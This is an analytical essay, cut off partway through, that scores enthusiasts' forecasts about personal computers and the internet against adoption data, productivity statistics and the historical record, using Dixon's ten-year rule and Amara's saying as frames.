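# How well technical enthusiasts have predicted the future: computers, the internet, video games, smartphones and cryptocurrency

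## The claim that technical enthusiasts see the future first

Technical enthusiasts are people with the skill to build or modify a technology who take it up early, often unpaid. They took up personal computers, the internet, video games and cryptocurrency while each was still obscure, and many of them said their technology would change how everyone lived. Sometimes they were right, sometimes they were right about the technology but wrong by decades about the date, and sometimes they were wrong. People in the technology industry have drawn a general rule from the successes, which is that you can learn what the public will be doing some years from now by looking at what enthusiasts are doing today.

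In March 2013, Chris Dixon, an American software developer and company founder, argued in a short post that the weekend projects of the smartest people become everyone's weekday activity ten years later (Dixon, 2013, *What the smartest people do on the weekend is what everyone else*). His examples were the PC, the web, blogs and most open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. He was then a new partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he later ran the cryptocurrency investments (Fortune, 2022). His index of posts lists an essay on the same theme from three years earlier, titled "The next big thing will start out looking like a toy".

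The programmer and essayist Paul Graham had used the ten-year figure before Dixon. Graham had noticed his friends going back to Apple computers, and in *Return of the Mac* he told businesses why they should care: "what hackers are doing now, everyone will be doing in ten years." MacDailyNews (2005) quoted the passage that March. His examples were the Unix operating system, bitmapped displays (screens that draw pictures as well as text) and the web, which he said were first popular in computer science departments and research labs. Many people in those places were working on salaries and grants rather than tinkering in their spare time, which matters for Dixon's explanation.

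Dixon's explanation was that business people vote with their dollars and mostly want a financial return soon, while engineers vote with their time and mostly want to invent something interesting. During the week, engineers mostly work on what business people will fund. At the weekend they choose for themselves, so their hobbies show what able people think is worth doing when it doesn't have to make money by next quarter. If companies neglect ideas that would take ten years to make money, those ideas will appear first as hobbies.

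This is a decent account of why hobbies might run ahead of corporate budgets, but it doesn't explain why something that fascinates engineers should turn out to be useful to a dentist or a parent. *Amara's Law* (2026), a Digitopoly column by the economist Shane Greenstein, describes products for both. VideaHealth had software that found cavities in X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but they were won over by a coloured overlay that they could show to patients who were putting off a filling. The designers of Encarta, an encyclopedia on disc, studied shoppers and concluded that a parent would give the product three minutes at most before deciding, so they designed the pictures and sounds to attract attention in the store. Engineers following their own interests would not have come up with either solution.

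If Dixon's rule held anyway, it would be very useful. Forecasting social change is expensive and mostly fails, whereas anyone can go to a club meeting or read a hobbyists' forum for free. Schools could use the rule to decide what to teach, and governments could use it to see what they would soon have to regulate. Investors already use it. Brad Feld, who funds young companies, responded to the essay by saying that he had long asked founders the weekend question, and he called their answers fascinating and occasionally very confusing (Feld, 2013). *The Future of Tech, with Chris Dixon* (Dixon and O'Shaughnessy, 2017), a podcast interview that the CFA Institute carried for investment professionals, presents the same idea as Dixon's rule of thumb for spotting trends.

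Feld's own answer to the question included writing, reading and long-distance running. Clever people spend most weekends on things like these, and no one treats them as a forecast. The rule gives little help in deciding which hobbies count.

### Four questions and a date

"Enthusiasts were right about the internet" could mean several things, and a person can be right about one of them and badly wrong about another. The cases below therefore put the same four questions to every forecast:

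1. Did anyone build the technology?
2. Did most people adopt it?
3. Did they use it for what enthusiasts said they would?
4. Did it have the social effects that enthusiasts forecast?

A forecast can be right on some of these questions and wrong on others, as digital music shows. A user of Napster, the service through which people swapped compressed music files around 2000, might have forecast that most people would get their music over the internet, that they would copy files from one another, and that the record companies would collapse as a result. The technology arrived and most people took it up, so the forecast passes the first two questions. But Digitopoly describes a different system emerging over the next two decades, in which listeners pay a monthly fee for licensed streaming services, chiefly Spotify and Apple Music, and the owners of the recordings get a share. The forecast therefore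 fails the third and fourth questions, though the user would probably still remember it as correct twenty years later.

Whether "everyone else" ended up doing what the engineers did depends on how literally one takes the sentence. Millions of people use websites that run on the kind of database programmers were excited about in 2013, but hardly anyone outside the software trade has knowingly used such a database. Dixon made a weaker claim, that present-day hobbies are a good bet to seed future industries, and a stronger one, that everyone will be doing them. An industry that employs a hundred thousand people would satisfy the weaker claim but fall far short of the stronger one.

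Timing error is the gap between the date a forecaster named or implied and the date the thing happened. Dixon's ten-year rule lets us estimate it for drones. When Fred Wilson, another venture capitalist, wrote about Dixon's essay in AVC's *Hobbyists* (2013), one reader recalled building radio-controlled helicopters in the 1980s. The rule would have put small unmanned aircraft into ordinary working life at some point in the 1990s, but Wilson was still asking in the 2013 comments how drones would get from hobby to business. By then the timing error was at least fourteen years. An investor or a school that acts on a correct forecast fifteen years too early can lose as much money as one that acts on a wrong forecast.

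### Hits, false positives and misses

Judging how well enthusiasts forecast requires counting their hits, false positives and misses. A hit is a technology they backed that spread widely, and a false positive is one they backed that did not. A miss is a technology that spread widely although they ignored or dismissed it.

Dixon's examples are all hits, and so are Graham's. This is selection bias: judging a record from the cases that people remember, which are mostly the successes. It is like asking only the restaurants still in business whether opening a restaurant is a good idea. Suppose that enthusiasts in some period got excited about five technologies and four of them spread. Now suppose that they got excited about forty and four spread. They were right 80% of the time in the first history and 10% of the time in the second, yet an essayist looking back would write down the same four names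 in both. The list of winners is accurate and says nothing about the failure rate. (Nor would the failure rate settle the matter alone. One also wants the base rate, the share of all comparable new technologies that go on to spread widely, and the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often enthusiasm appears before successes than before failures.)

The comments on Wilson's post are a sample of what technically minded people found exciting in one week of 2013, before anyone could pick out the successes in hindsight. Readers of AVC proposed do-it-yourself data science, drones, urban farming, homeopathy and atomic energy. One of them explained that building a small fusion device at home is easy and that the hard part is getting any energy out of it. A writer looking for examples today would choose the drones and leave out the home fusion, without intending to mislead.

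Dixon did name some hobbies in advance. His essay listed those that had momentum at the time, in a sentence quoted by AVC: Bitcoin and similar currencies, NoSQL databases (the programmers' enthusiasm mentioned above), the internet of things, 3D printing, touch-free ways of controlling a computer, and small-batch hardware of the sort that people funded on Kickstarter. He could not have known how these would turn out, so the list is far better evidence than the PC and the web, and his ten-year period ended in March 2023. Six items are still very few, however, and Dixon's job was to find investments. Wilson, who admired the list, said that his firm already had money in most of it. Investors who believe in a hobby can fund its growth into an industry, which may make the forecast more accurate, but the hobbyists' foresight then deserves only part of the credit. Wilson also wondered whether these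 were already the hobbies of the past few years, in which case a really early observer should have been looking elsewhere.

Misses are harder to find than false positives, because people who ignore a technology seldom leave a record of ignoring it. Dixon (2020) later supplied some candidates in *Inside-Out vs. Outside-In*, which divides new computing technologies by where they start. Open-source software began on the fringes, as a niche movement against copyright, while established institutions pioneered the modern touchscreen smartphone (Apple), machine learning (university and corporate labs) and cloud computing (Amazon and other large companies). The web belongs partly to both groups, since it came out of a physics laboratory before hobbyists and entrepreneurs built it up.

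This is a large concession from Dixon, who wrote the 2013 essay. Someone who had watched only garages and dorm rooms might have been late to three of the most important developments in computing of the past few decades. Enthusiasts did not necessarily miss all three, because they can take up a technology that a large company invented, but whether they did has to be checked in each case. In the same article, published on Andreessen Horowitz's site, a16z, Dixon also argues that the two kinds reinforce each other: phones put computers in the hands of billions of people, and social media gave those people a reason to keep using them. Social media, he added, had "arrived disguised as a way to share what you had for lunch." If he is right, someone who watched the early users closely would have picked out the right technology but misunderstood what it was for.

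### Amara's saying, and the trouble with undated forecasts

Defenders of a forecast that has not yet come true often cite the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. The saying is attributed to Roy Amara (1925–2007), an engineer and longtime president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation.

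It is unclear where Amara first made the remark. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates it to 1978 but gives no source for the year. Boing Boing's obituary, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), prints the familiar wording without a date. The fullest account is from the forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984 and whose recollection appears in Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo believed the remark first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. He said Amara considered it an observation, felt no ownership of it and was a little uncomfortable when others called it his law. Saffo has also been credited with the line. Atkins's *Amara's law* (2001) relays an email in which Richard Dalton of the Institute corrected that attribution and admitted that colleagues there disagreed about the exact words.

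The saying is attributed to Amara because people who worked with him remember him using it, which is fair evidence that he said it but poor evidence that he was the first. As Futility Closet points out, the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider published a similar saying in 1965, and he was already calling it a "modern maxim".

Amara's version of the saying is hard to test because it does not define the short run or the long run. If a technology disappoints after ten years, its supporters can reply that the long run hasn't started, and they can say the same after thirty, so no result would count against the saying.

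Others have given specific time spans, and these conflict. According to Licklider's maxim, people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates, in a 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead* quoted by WIST (2023), makes the same contrast between two years and ten. Matt Ridley, a British science writer, thinks that people expect too much of the first ten years and too little of the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. So at ten years, Gates has people expecting too little, Ridley has them expecting too much, and Dixon and Graham have enthusiasts getting it right. Ridley's leading example also doesn't fit his fifteen-year figure. He says that the worldwide network of linked computers in William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer* looked overrated fifteen years later, when the dotcom bubble burst.

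Selection bias is a problem here too. A technology that nobody adopts has no long-run effect to underestimate, so only technologies that people adopted can illustrate the second half of the saying. Ridley's historical cases are steam locomotives, electricity, the internet and the human genome. Electricity is a good example. Inventors had perfected the bulb, the dynamo and the motor by 1885, but factories changed only in the early decades of the twentieth century. Still, the saying would not have helped someone in 1895 tell whether a disappointing invention was another electricity or just a disappointment.

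Digitopoly makes a better case for it by explaining each half. Purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and copyright law slow the adoption of new products, and designers seldom see these obstacles from the lab. Later, once firms and users have worked around them, their many separate experiments add up to something no one planned. The column's example is the commercial internet of 2025. Nobody in 1995 could have designed it, because the knowledge it required did not yet exist in any one place, and the column dismisses anyone's claim to have predicted it.

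If that is correct, enthusiasts should predict well whether someone will build a technology, since building is what they know about. They should be tolerably good at predicting whether people will adopt it, but give dates that are too early. They should be worst at predicting what people will use it for and what it will do to society. Each case below ends with a short verdict on these four questions and gives the timing error where a forecaster stated or implied a date.

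## Personal computers

The personal computer is first on Chris Dixon's list of weekend hobbies that everyone later took up, and it is one of the better examples of his rule. By March 1975 about 1,500 buyers had received the first popular model, usually as a kit they had to solder together. By the summer of 2000 half of American households had a computer. The usual account, that hobbyists saw this coming and executives did not, is roughly true of the spread of the machines but much less true of what people would do with them.

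### What enthusiasts forecast

In 1968 computers normally belonged to organisations, which kept them in dedicated rooms. Licklider, a computing pioneer, had started the Pentagon programme that funded research on interactive computing, in which the machine answers the user at once instead of returning a printout the next day. Robert Taylor was running the programme by then. *The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) forecast that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. The two men had just been to a technical meeting at which everyone worked from shared screens, and they thought the group had done a week's work in two days. They admitted that some people in their field were confident "to the point of religious zeal".

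They estimated that an hour of communicating by computer cost about $16, less than an hour's daytime telephone call between Boston and Washington. The cost of processing had halved at least every two years for two decades, so they expected it to halve at least three more times in the next six years, cutting the processing part of the bill from $5 an hour to about 63 cents. Their target was 1974, the earliest date at which they thought working networks might reach a useful size if everyone joined in. They worried about the price of terminals, which no one yet mass-produced, and the price of sending data over telephone lines, which was hardly falling.

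The halvings continued for decades, and Licklider and Taylor were right that computing would become cheap before most people were ready for it. But they wrongly expected users to have a screen and a keyboard connected to a large, shared computer elsewhere. They thought nobody could develop such systems "in small ways on small machines", but people bought small machines first and connected them later.

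Licklider and Taylor gave no calculations to support their claims about society. They predicted that people on the network would be happier because they would choose their companions by common interests rather than by proximity. Everyone who could afford a terminal would find a calling, and unemployment would disappear forever because debugging the software would keep the whole population busy. Clark, Field and Richards (2010), in *Computer networks and the Internet*, a history of such forecasts, allow that this last prediction may have been a wry comment on working with computers. But Licklider and Taylor also seriously predicted that the network's effect on society would be good or bad depending on whether being online was a privilege or a right. If only a favoured group had access, they wrote, the network might widen the gap in people's intellectual opportunities.

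Ted Nelson, who had no Pentagon budget, published *Computer Lib / Dream Machines* (Nelson 1974) himself. In it he calls himself a "computer fanatic" but says that he is not a skilled programmer, so he only just counts as a technical enthusiast. He thought that a priesthood of experts was keeping computers from the public, and wrote, "I want to see computers useful to individuals, and the sooner the better" (reproduced in Whiki's *Nelson 1974*).

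Nelson's plainest forecast about machines was that computers would "very soon" become part of every medium for presenting things and thinking about them. That was right if "very soon" is read loosely. Most of the rest is about what ought to happen. Nelson argued that everybody should understand computers, and that schools should stop using them for drills and let pupils explore linked text and pictures freely, which he thought would give the human mind its first real chance to grow to its full potential. Recommendations are hard to score as predictions, but a reader in 1974 could have taken from the book that most people would come to understand computers and that computers would end the dominance of the conventional classroom. Most people now use computers with little idea of how they work, and most children are still taught in classes that follow a set curriculum.

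Hobbyists could buy the Altair 8800, which a small New Mexico company called MITS began selling in early 1975 for about $400. It had no keyboard or screen. The owner entered a program by flipping switches and read the result from a row of lights. On 5 March, 32 people met in a garage south of San Francisco to talk about the Altair and machines of their own design. The first newsletter of the Homebrew Computer Club (1975) records that six of them already had a homemade computer running.

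Someone at the meeting asked what people would do with a computer at home. Members suggested text editing, storing records, controlling the heating, alarms and sprinklers, tuning the car, cooking, games of all kinds, music, small robots, education, small-business work and "neighborhood memory networks". Text editing, games, music and education were good predictions, while cooking and robots were poor ones. Computers came to control heating and alarms in many homes, but decades later and mostly inside dedicated devices. Fred Moore, the newsletter's editor, added that he expected unconventional uses, "most of which no one has thought of yet", a sensible prediction but one so broad that it was unlikely to be wrong.

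Moore soon became bolder. In June, MITS brought a travelling exhibit to a Palo Alto hotel, and more than 150 people came. Moore (1975), in *Homebrew Computer Club Newsletter number four*, took this as overwhelming evidence that "the people want computers", probably for entertainment and education. But the audience were amateurs and experimenters who had come to look at a new electronic toy, so their interest was poor evidence of what anyone else wanted. Moore's economic prediction was better. He expected the Altair to prompt other companies to compete, which would bring prices down as it had for pocket calculators. Within about two years, Apple, Commodore and Tandy were all selling ready-built computers. The club also grew quickly, and after a year Reiling (1976), in *Homebrew Computer Club Newsletter*, put attendance above 250.

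### What the computer industry forecast

Enthusiasts' predictions look even better compared with the forecasts that large companies supposedly made. RCA, the American electronics firm, reportedly predicted in 1968 that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. By 1989 the country had about 45 million, some two hundred times as many. Both figures come from *Prediction Problems*, a page on a Virginia Tech computer science server, which gives a source only for the 45 million. The page also repeats two stories that lack good evidence: that the head of the US patent office thought in 1899 that everything had already been invented, and that Thomas Watson of IBM thought there was a world market for five computers.

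The RCA forecast may be genuine, but it is weak evidence. The reasoning the page attributes to RCA is at least plausible. Computers in 1968 were large, expensive and hard to operate, and a forecaster who assumed they would stay that way would have predicted a small number. Other professionals did not assume this. *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact* (Ware, 1966), a RAND Corporation paper, had already described computing as entering an "explosive phase".

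Ken Olsen is the industry's best-known doubter. He ran Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), at its peak the second-largest computer company in the country, and supposedly told a 1977 meeting of the World Future Society that no individual had any reason to have a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the line to a 1984 book of bad predictions, whose compilers had heard it from David Ahl in 1982. Ahl was not a neutral source, because he had proposed that DEC sell a personal computer while he worked there, and by his account the plan was dropped when Olsen said much the same thing in a meeting. In a follow-up under the same title, O'Toole (2017) credited a correspondent with finding citations in *Creative Computing*, but Ahl had founded that magazine, so they may not be independent of his account.

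Olsen told Edgar Schein, the historian of DEC, in 2000 that he had objected to a central computer running every detail of domestic life. He had computers at home, and his wife played Scrabble on them. Snopes accepts this account and classes the popular version as legend. It deserves some caution, because Olsen gave it 23 years after the remark and had the most to gain from it. If it is accurate, though, he was rejecting the computer-run heating, sprinklers and cooking that the Homebrew members had listed two years before his remark, and on that point he was more accurate than they were for a long time.

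A remark from about 1983 is stronger evidence that Olsen misjudged the personal computer. In a *Business Week* passage that O'Toole found, but saw only in a search of scanned pages, Olsen says that the personal computer will "fall flat on its face in business" because office workers want to share files. They did, but offices met that need by connecting personal computers together, which hurt DEC.

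Olsen is an odd villain because he had once been an enthusiast for small computers. In the Smithsonian's *Interview with Ken Olsen*, he said that DEC's first computer, the PDP-1, sold for $110,000 when other machines cost $1 million to $3 million, and that an individual could sit down and use it much as people use a personal computer. He and his colleagues felt a "missionary zeal" and insisted that computers should be fun, when many people in the business found the idea almost improper. MIT students wrote the game *Spacewar!* on a PDP-1. By the early 1980s, Olsen was defending his own generation of small computers against personal computers, which were smaller still.

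Gordon Bell, who led research and development at DEC, argued in a talk in Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine* that engineers who are building a product tend to be too cautious, because they can see only about two product cycles ahead. He thought visionaries who don't have to build anything are too optimistic. He had made both mistakes. In 1972 he correctly forecast cheaper computers on a single chip, but he also expected chips to stop improving after six more years. In 1960 he forecast speech recognition by 1980, but he later concluded that the problem would take forty years to solve. He estimated that his predictions were usually off by a factor of two.

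### Who bought one, and when

Under the ten-year rule, everyone should have been doing by 1985 what hobbyists were doing in 1975. Kominski and Newburger, two Census Bureau researchers, found in *Access Denied* (1999) that 7.9% of American households had a computer in the autumn of 1984. The share did not pass half until 2000, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Census Bureau Reports on Computer, Internet Access* (2001). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* continues the series to 2015.

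| Year | US households with a computer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 7.9% | Kominski and Newburger |
| 1989 | 14.4% | Kominski and Newburger |
| 1993 | 22.8% | Kominski and Newburger |
| 1997 | 36.6% | Kominski and Newburger |
| 2000 | 51% | International Information Programs |
| 2015 | 79% | U.S. Census Bureau |

Later figures are higher partly because they come from a different survey, which counts smartphones as computers. In that survey, 95% of households had some kind of computer in 2021, but the U.S. Census Bureau found that only 81% had a desktop or laptop.

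In 1985, the hobbyists' predictions would probably have looked wrong. Commodore and Texas Instruments had fought a price war that brought simple home computers down to about $100, and millions of families bought one, but then demand dropped. Texas Instruments left the home market in late 1983 after heavy losses, and Timex and Coleco soon followed. IBM discontinued its home model, the PCjr, in the spring of 1985, and Apple laid off about a fifth of its staff that summer.

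Many families had found little use for a home computer. Kominski and Newburger report that in 1984 only 53% of adults with a computer at home used it, compared with 74% of children. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 59% of the adults who did use one were learning how to use it. Olsen seems to have noticed this early. Another contributor to the discussion that O'Toole joined had found a 1982 trade-magazine snippet in which Olsen apparently remarks that home computers were sitting unused in closets.

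The Census figures also bear on Licklider and Taylor's question about privilege. In 1997, fewer than one in four households with incomes below $35,000 owned a computer, while over 60% of households headed by someone with a bachelor's degree did. Kominski and Newburger found that the relative gaps between groups had narrowed since 1984, but many of the absolute gaps had grown. Schools partly made up for this, since 62% of the poorest children and 75% of the richest used a computer there, a much smaller difference than at home. The gap in ownership has not fully closed. Digitunity's *Previously Unpublished Data Highlights Persistent U.S. Computer Ownership Gap in Detail*, a report by a group that campaigns on the issue, shows that one household in seven had either no computer or only a smartphone in 2023.

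### The use that sold machines

For years, people commonly predicted that families would use computers for recipes and household accounts. In 1969 the Neiman Marcus department store offered a Honeywell "kitchen computer" for about $10,000, with built-in recipes and a panel of switches and lights for the cook to use. No one is known to have bought one. In 1977 Apple advertised the Apple II with a picture of the machine on a kitchen table, and again suggested using it for recipes and family finances.

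VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, gave businesses a reason to buy the Apple II. It went on sale in 1979. Dan Bricklin was a programmer who had gone to Harvard Business School, where students and professors worked out financial plans by hand as tables of figures. If one assumption changed, they had to recalculate every number that depended on it. Bricklin imagined a table that would recalculate itself, and his friend Bob Frankston wrote most of the program. Each cell in a spreadsheet holds either a number or a formula that refers to other cells. A shopkeeper can enter a price, a sales volume and a rent, write a formula for the profit, then change the price and see the new profit at once.

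VisiCalc cost about $100 and at first ran only on an Apple II, which cost well over $2,000 with enough memory and a disk drive. Historians of computing estimate that people bought about 25,000 of the 130,000 Apple computers sold by September 1980 in order to run VisiCalc, which had then been on sale for less than a year. Ben Rosen, an electronics analyst at Morgan Stanley, came close to predicting this. In July 1979, after seeing a demonstration but before the program was on sale, he wrote to investors that VisiCalc might become the tail that wagged the personal computer dog.

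The hobbyists did not miss the spreadsheet entirely, since "small-business work" was on the Homebrew list and Bricklin himself had an enthusiast's skills. But he also had a business student's problem, which most hobbyists did not. Bell advised forecasters never to take themselves for the average user. He thought computing had advanced quickly because designers built what they themselves wanted to use, and that for the same reason they often built things other people found unfriendly.

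Enthusiasm still contributed to the personal computer's success. Mitch Kapor found Nelson's *Computer Lib / Dream Machines* in Harvard Square while he was a junior programmer. In a note printed beside the book's text, he recalls that it sustained him until he bought an Apple II. He later designed Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet that helped sell IBM's personal computer after 1983, as VisiCalc had helped sell Apple's. Nelson had hoped to free people from corporate computing, but Kapor's spreadsheet became corporations' favourite program.

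Computers became common in offices well before they did in homes. About a quarter of American workers used one at work in 1984, when fewer than one household in twelve had one, and about half of workers did in 1997. The Census counted 13.7 million households with a computer in 1989, according to Tech Monitor. If the estimate of 45 million computers in that year is about right, most of them must have been outside the home. The other standard forecast, that computers would be used for teaching, did well if measured by use in schools. The share of schoolchildren who used a computer at school rose from 28% in 1984 to 71% in 1997, but schooling did not change in the way Nelson wanted.

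### The missing productivity

Licklider and Taylor had promised that computers would make office work more efficient. As offices bought them, economists looked for the effect in labour productivity, the value of what people produce per hour worked. In the United States, it had grown by nearly 3% a year for 25 years after the Second World War, but after 1973 it grew at about half that rate, even as businesses bought more computers. In July 1987, a few months before he won the Nobel prize in economics, Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

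There may have been no puzzle, because computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that computing equipment made up only about 2% of American business capital, so even an excellent return on it would have added little to the total. Another possibility is that the statistics undercounted improvements in services, such as being able to get cash from a machine at midnight.

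The economic historian Paul David offered a third explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that the same thing had happened with electricity. A factory of the 1880s had one large steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The building had to be compact, often with several floors, and strong enough to hold up the shafts. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, and the whole system had to turn even when only one machine was in use.

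Factory owners who first adopted electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so they could be light single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order the work moved. If one line stopped, the others kept running. But this required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and owners were reluctant to scrap old factories that still worked.

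Electric motors therefore provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after Edison opened his first power stations, and only about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. On this view, offices in the 1980s were still like the early factories that attached a new motor to an old shaft. They used computers to type the same memos and print the same forms, and often kept the paper files as well.

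The argument is attractive, but it depends on the starting date. Edison's stations opened in 1882, so the wait for productivity gains from electricity was about forty years. Counting forty years from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s gives the early 1990s, just before productivity growth recovered, while counting from the Altair of 1975 gives 2015, when growth was poor. The comparison shows that a technology can have a large effect after a long delay. Nobody in 1990 could have used it to predict when the effect of computers would come, or whether it would come at all.

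From about 1995 to 2004, American labour productivity again grew by close to 3% a year. Oliner and Sichel, who had earlier thought there were too few computers to matter, attributed about two-thirds of the late-1990s acceleration to making and using information technology. Solow agreed in 2000 that computers now showed up in the figures. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, objected at the time that much of the gain was in factories that made computers, and that the firms using them had gained much less. The best evidence for David's mechanism comes from individual companies. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed more than 500 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and found that the measured benefit of computers was up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one. This fits David's view that firms had to reorganise before they could benefit fully from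 computers.

Growth in output per hour fell back to about 1.5% a year around 2005, although more people had computers than ever. Still, a decade at 3% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. This large gain came twenty years after the Altair, and computers of every size contributed to it, along with the networks that connected them.

### Verdict

Enthusiasts were right that cheap computers for individuals were possible and that most people would want one. MITS and its rivals built them almost at once. Moore gave no date, but the ten-year rule implies 1985, and half of households had a computer only in 2000, about fifteen years later. Enthusiasts predicted uses moderately well. They listed games, writing and education from the start, but the spreadsheet, which brought in business buyers, was at best covered by a vague entry about small firms.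 Their social forecasts were the least accurate. Licklider and Taylor rightly warned about unequal access, and work did become more productive, though very late, but the public never came to understand computers as Nelson had forecast.

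## The internet

The Pentagon's ARPAnet, the network that Licklider and Taylor described in 1968, connected its first laboratories a year later. In 1967 Lawrence Roberts, who led the project, had listed five uses for it: spreading work across several computers, sharing data, sharing programs, running jobs on a distant machine, and sending messages. He thought sending messages was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". According to Clark and colleagues, users took up email in large numbers as soon as they could get it, and it became the network's main use.

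Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, worked out how to send messages across a network in small separate packets, which is how the internet still works. The telephone industry doubted the idea. Baran recalled AT&T telling him that it would fail, and that in any case the company would not compete with itself. As late as 1994, some members of a National Academies committee refused to let its report name the internet as the future of networking, because they expected a commercial successor to replace it. People who backed the internet that year were therefore taking a position that experts still disputed.

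### What Elon University collected

*Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) reports on 244 predictions that two academics and twelve students at Elon University in North Carolina gathered from the press. The predictions date from between 1993, when the first consumer-friendly web browser appeared, and 1995, when the American government stopped funding the network. The project was modeled on a 1983 study by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, who sorted 186 predictions about the telephone.

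They searched a newspaper database for terms such as "internet" and "information superhighway" alongside words such as "predict" and "forecast". They relied most on *The New York Times* and *Wired*, a magazine founded in 1993 for people excited about digital technology. They also used other newspapers, *Time*, *Newsweek* and *Being Digital* (1995), a popular book by Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the MIT Media Lab.

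The researchers recorded who made each statement and what it was about. They also used Pool's scheme to separate forecasts about how people would use the technology, forecasts about how society would change, and forecasts that linked the two. They found nine themes. Forecasters predicted that the internet would transform society, the economy, schools and the professions, and make the world smaller. They also predicted that it would depend on good content and on fast, reliable connections, lead to new hardware and software, and create security and privacy problems.

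The collection is an imperfect sample of technical enthusiasts. Most of the forecasters had a stake in networks, but many were not engineers, and the collection includes only forecasts that an editor thought worth printing. Some statements also predate the stated period, including a banker's 1990 forecast that a tenth of the population would bank from home by the mid-1990s.

Book and Frontani say they did not try to grade the forecasts, because most were too vague to measure. They still conclude that "Forecasters were right", citing the freer flow of information, the new power of special-interest groups, and the sale of books and airline tickets online. They did not count how many of the 244 forecasts came true, so their work does not provide an accuracy rate.

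Their list of things that nobody forecast is more useful. No one in the collection foresaw the Postal Service's financial crisis, the boom in parcel delivery, or the fall in companies' long-distance telephone bills. They also report only one mention of spam, which is unfair to their forecasters, because they quote one person who expected it to grow exponentially and another who thought it might destroy the network.

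### How many people, and when

Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000. In 1992 Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic rules for exchanging data, forecast 100 million American users and tens of millions abroad by the end of the decade. Two years later he raised the total to 300 million.

Cerf was very close. About 100 million Americans were online in 1999, and roughly 280 million people worldwide. The main mistake in his earlier forecast was expecting too few users abroad. The internet reached the billion users Negroponte forecast in about 2005, five years later than he predicted. This was a much smaller error than that of the ten-year rule, which was off by fifteen years for personal computers.

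The number of internet users has kept growing, and ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that it is now 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world's population. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Michael Dertouzos, an MIT computer scientist in the Elon collection, warned that without intervention the technology would widen the gap between rich and poor nations, and poor countries have had to wait much longer for it.

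A 1993 *Washington Post* editorial, which suggested that any transformation was "many years, and perhaps decades, away", also looks more accurate when judged by the global figures. Book and Frontani count it among the sceptical predictions that were wrong. It was too pessimistic about the United States, where about half of adults were online by 2000, but half of humanity was not online until about 2018.

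### Shopping

Baran gave a talk to marketing people in about December 1966 on what their trade would be like in 2000. He recalled in 2001 that he had told them people would shop through a television set. Someone who wanted a drill would choose "hardware", then "tools", narrow the choice to two drills, and call up an independent review of each. People tend to remember their old forecasts as better than they were, but if his account is accurate, he described an online shop almost thirty years before Amazon opened.

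He was less accurate about the date. So was Dave Chalk, a technology commentator in the Elon collection, who forecast that 5% of all retail purchases would be online by the end of the 1990s, a figure he had deliberately kept low. The actual share was 0.6% in the last quarter of 1999 and 1.0% a year later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). It did not reach 5% until about 2012, roughly twelve years later than Chalk forecast.

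The U.S. Census Bureau put the online share of U.S. retail sales at 17.1% for the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026) gives the dollar total, and PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts the share at nearly 18%. Online shopping is a very large business, but shops and other offline sellers still take more than four-fifths of the money. Chalk expected this too. He thought people would read reviews online and then go to the shop, and that the internet would never replace the trip.

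Forecasters disagreed about who would make money from the internet. Many expected producers to sell directly to customers. Esther Dyson, an investor and newsletter publisher, instead expected much of the money to go to trusted intermediaries that filtered, selected and guaranteed what other people made. Amazon's marketplace, Apple's app store and Google's search advertising are all businesses of this kind. Book and Frontani found no one else in their collection who foresaw this.

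### Schools

Forecasts about internet access in schools and libraries came true quickly. The filmmaker George Lucas wanted a connection in every classroom as soon as possible. In 1994 about 3% of American public-school classrooms had one, and by 2005 about 94% did. David Pescovitz, a writer for *Wired*, forecast that almost all public libraries would offer free access within ten years, and by 2004 about 99% did.

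But access was supposed to lead to something better. Senator Bob Kerrey called the information superhighway the road to educational excellence. Jacques Leslie, another *Wired* contributor, expected networked computers to work as a Trojan horse that would quietly rearrange the classroom, and a London computer specialist, Daniel Max, forecast that there would be no teachers. (Negroponte kept faith longer than most, and in 2005 he founded One Laptop per Child.)

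The best evidence on test scores comes from a subsidy that the American government introduced in the late 1990s to help schools get online. Because poorer schools received larger discounts, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan could compare Californian schools that had different incentives to connect. They estimated that by 2001 the subsidy had given the state about two-thirds more connected classrooms than it would otherwise have had, but found no measurable effect on test scores. Across the country, thirteen-year-olds also did no better in reading or mathematics in 2023 than in 1996. Scores had risen in between and then fallen, partly because of the pandemic, so other changes may have hidden some benefit from the internet. Even so, these results do not support forecasts of a transformation.

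### A connected and more democratic world
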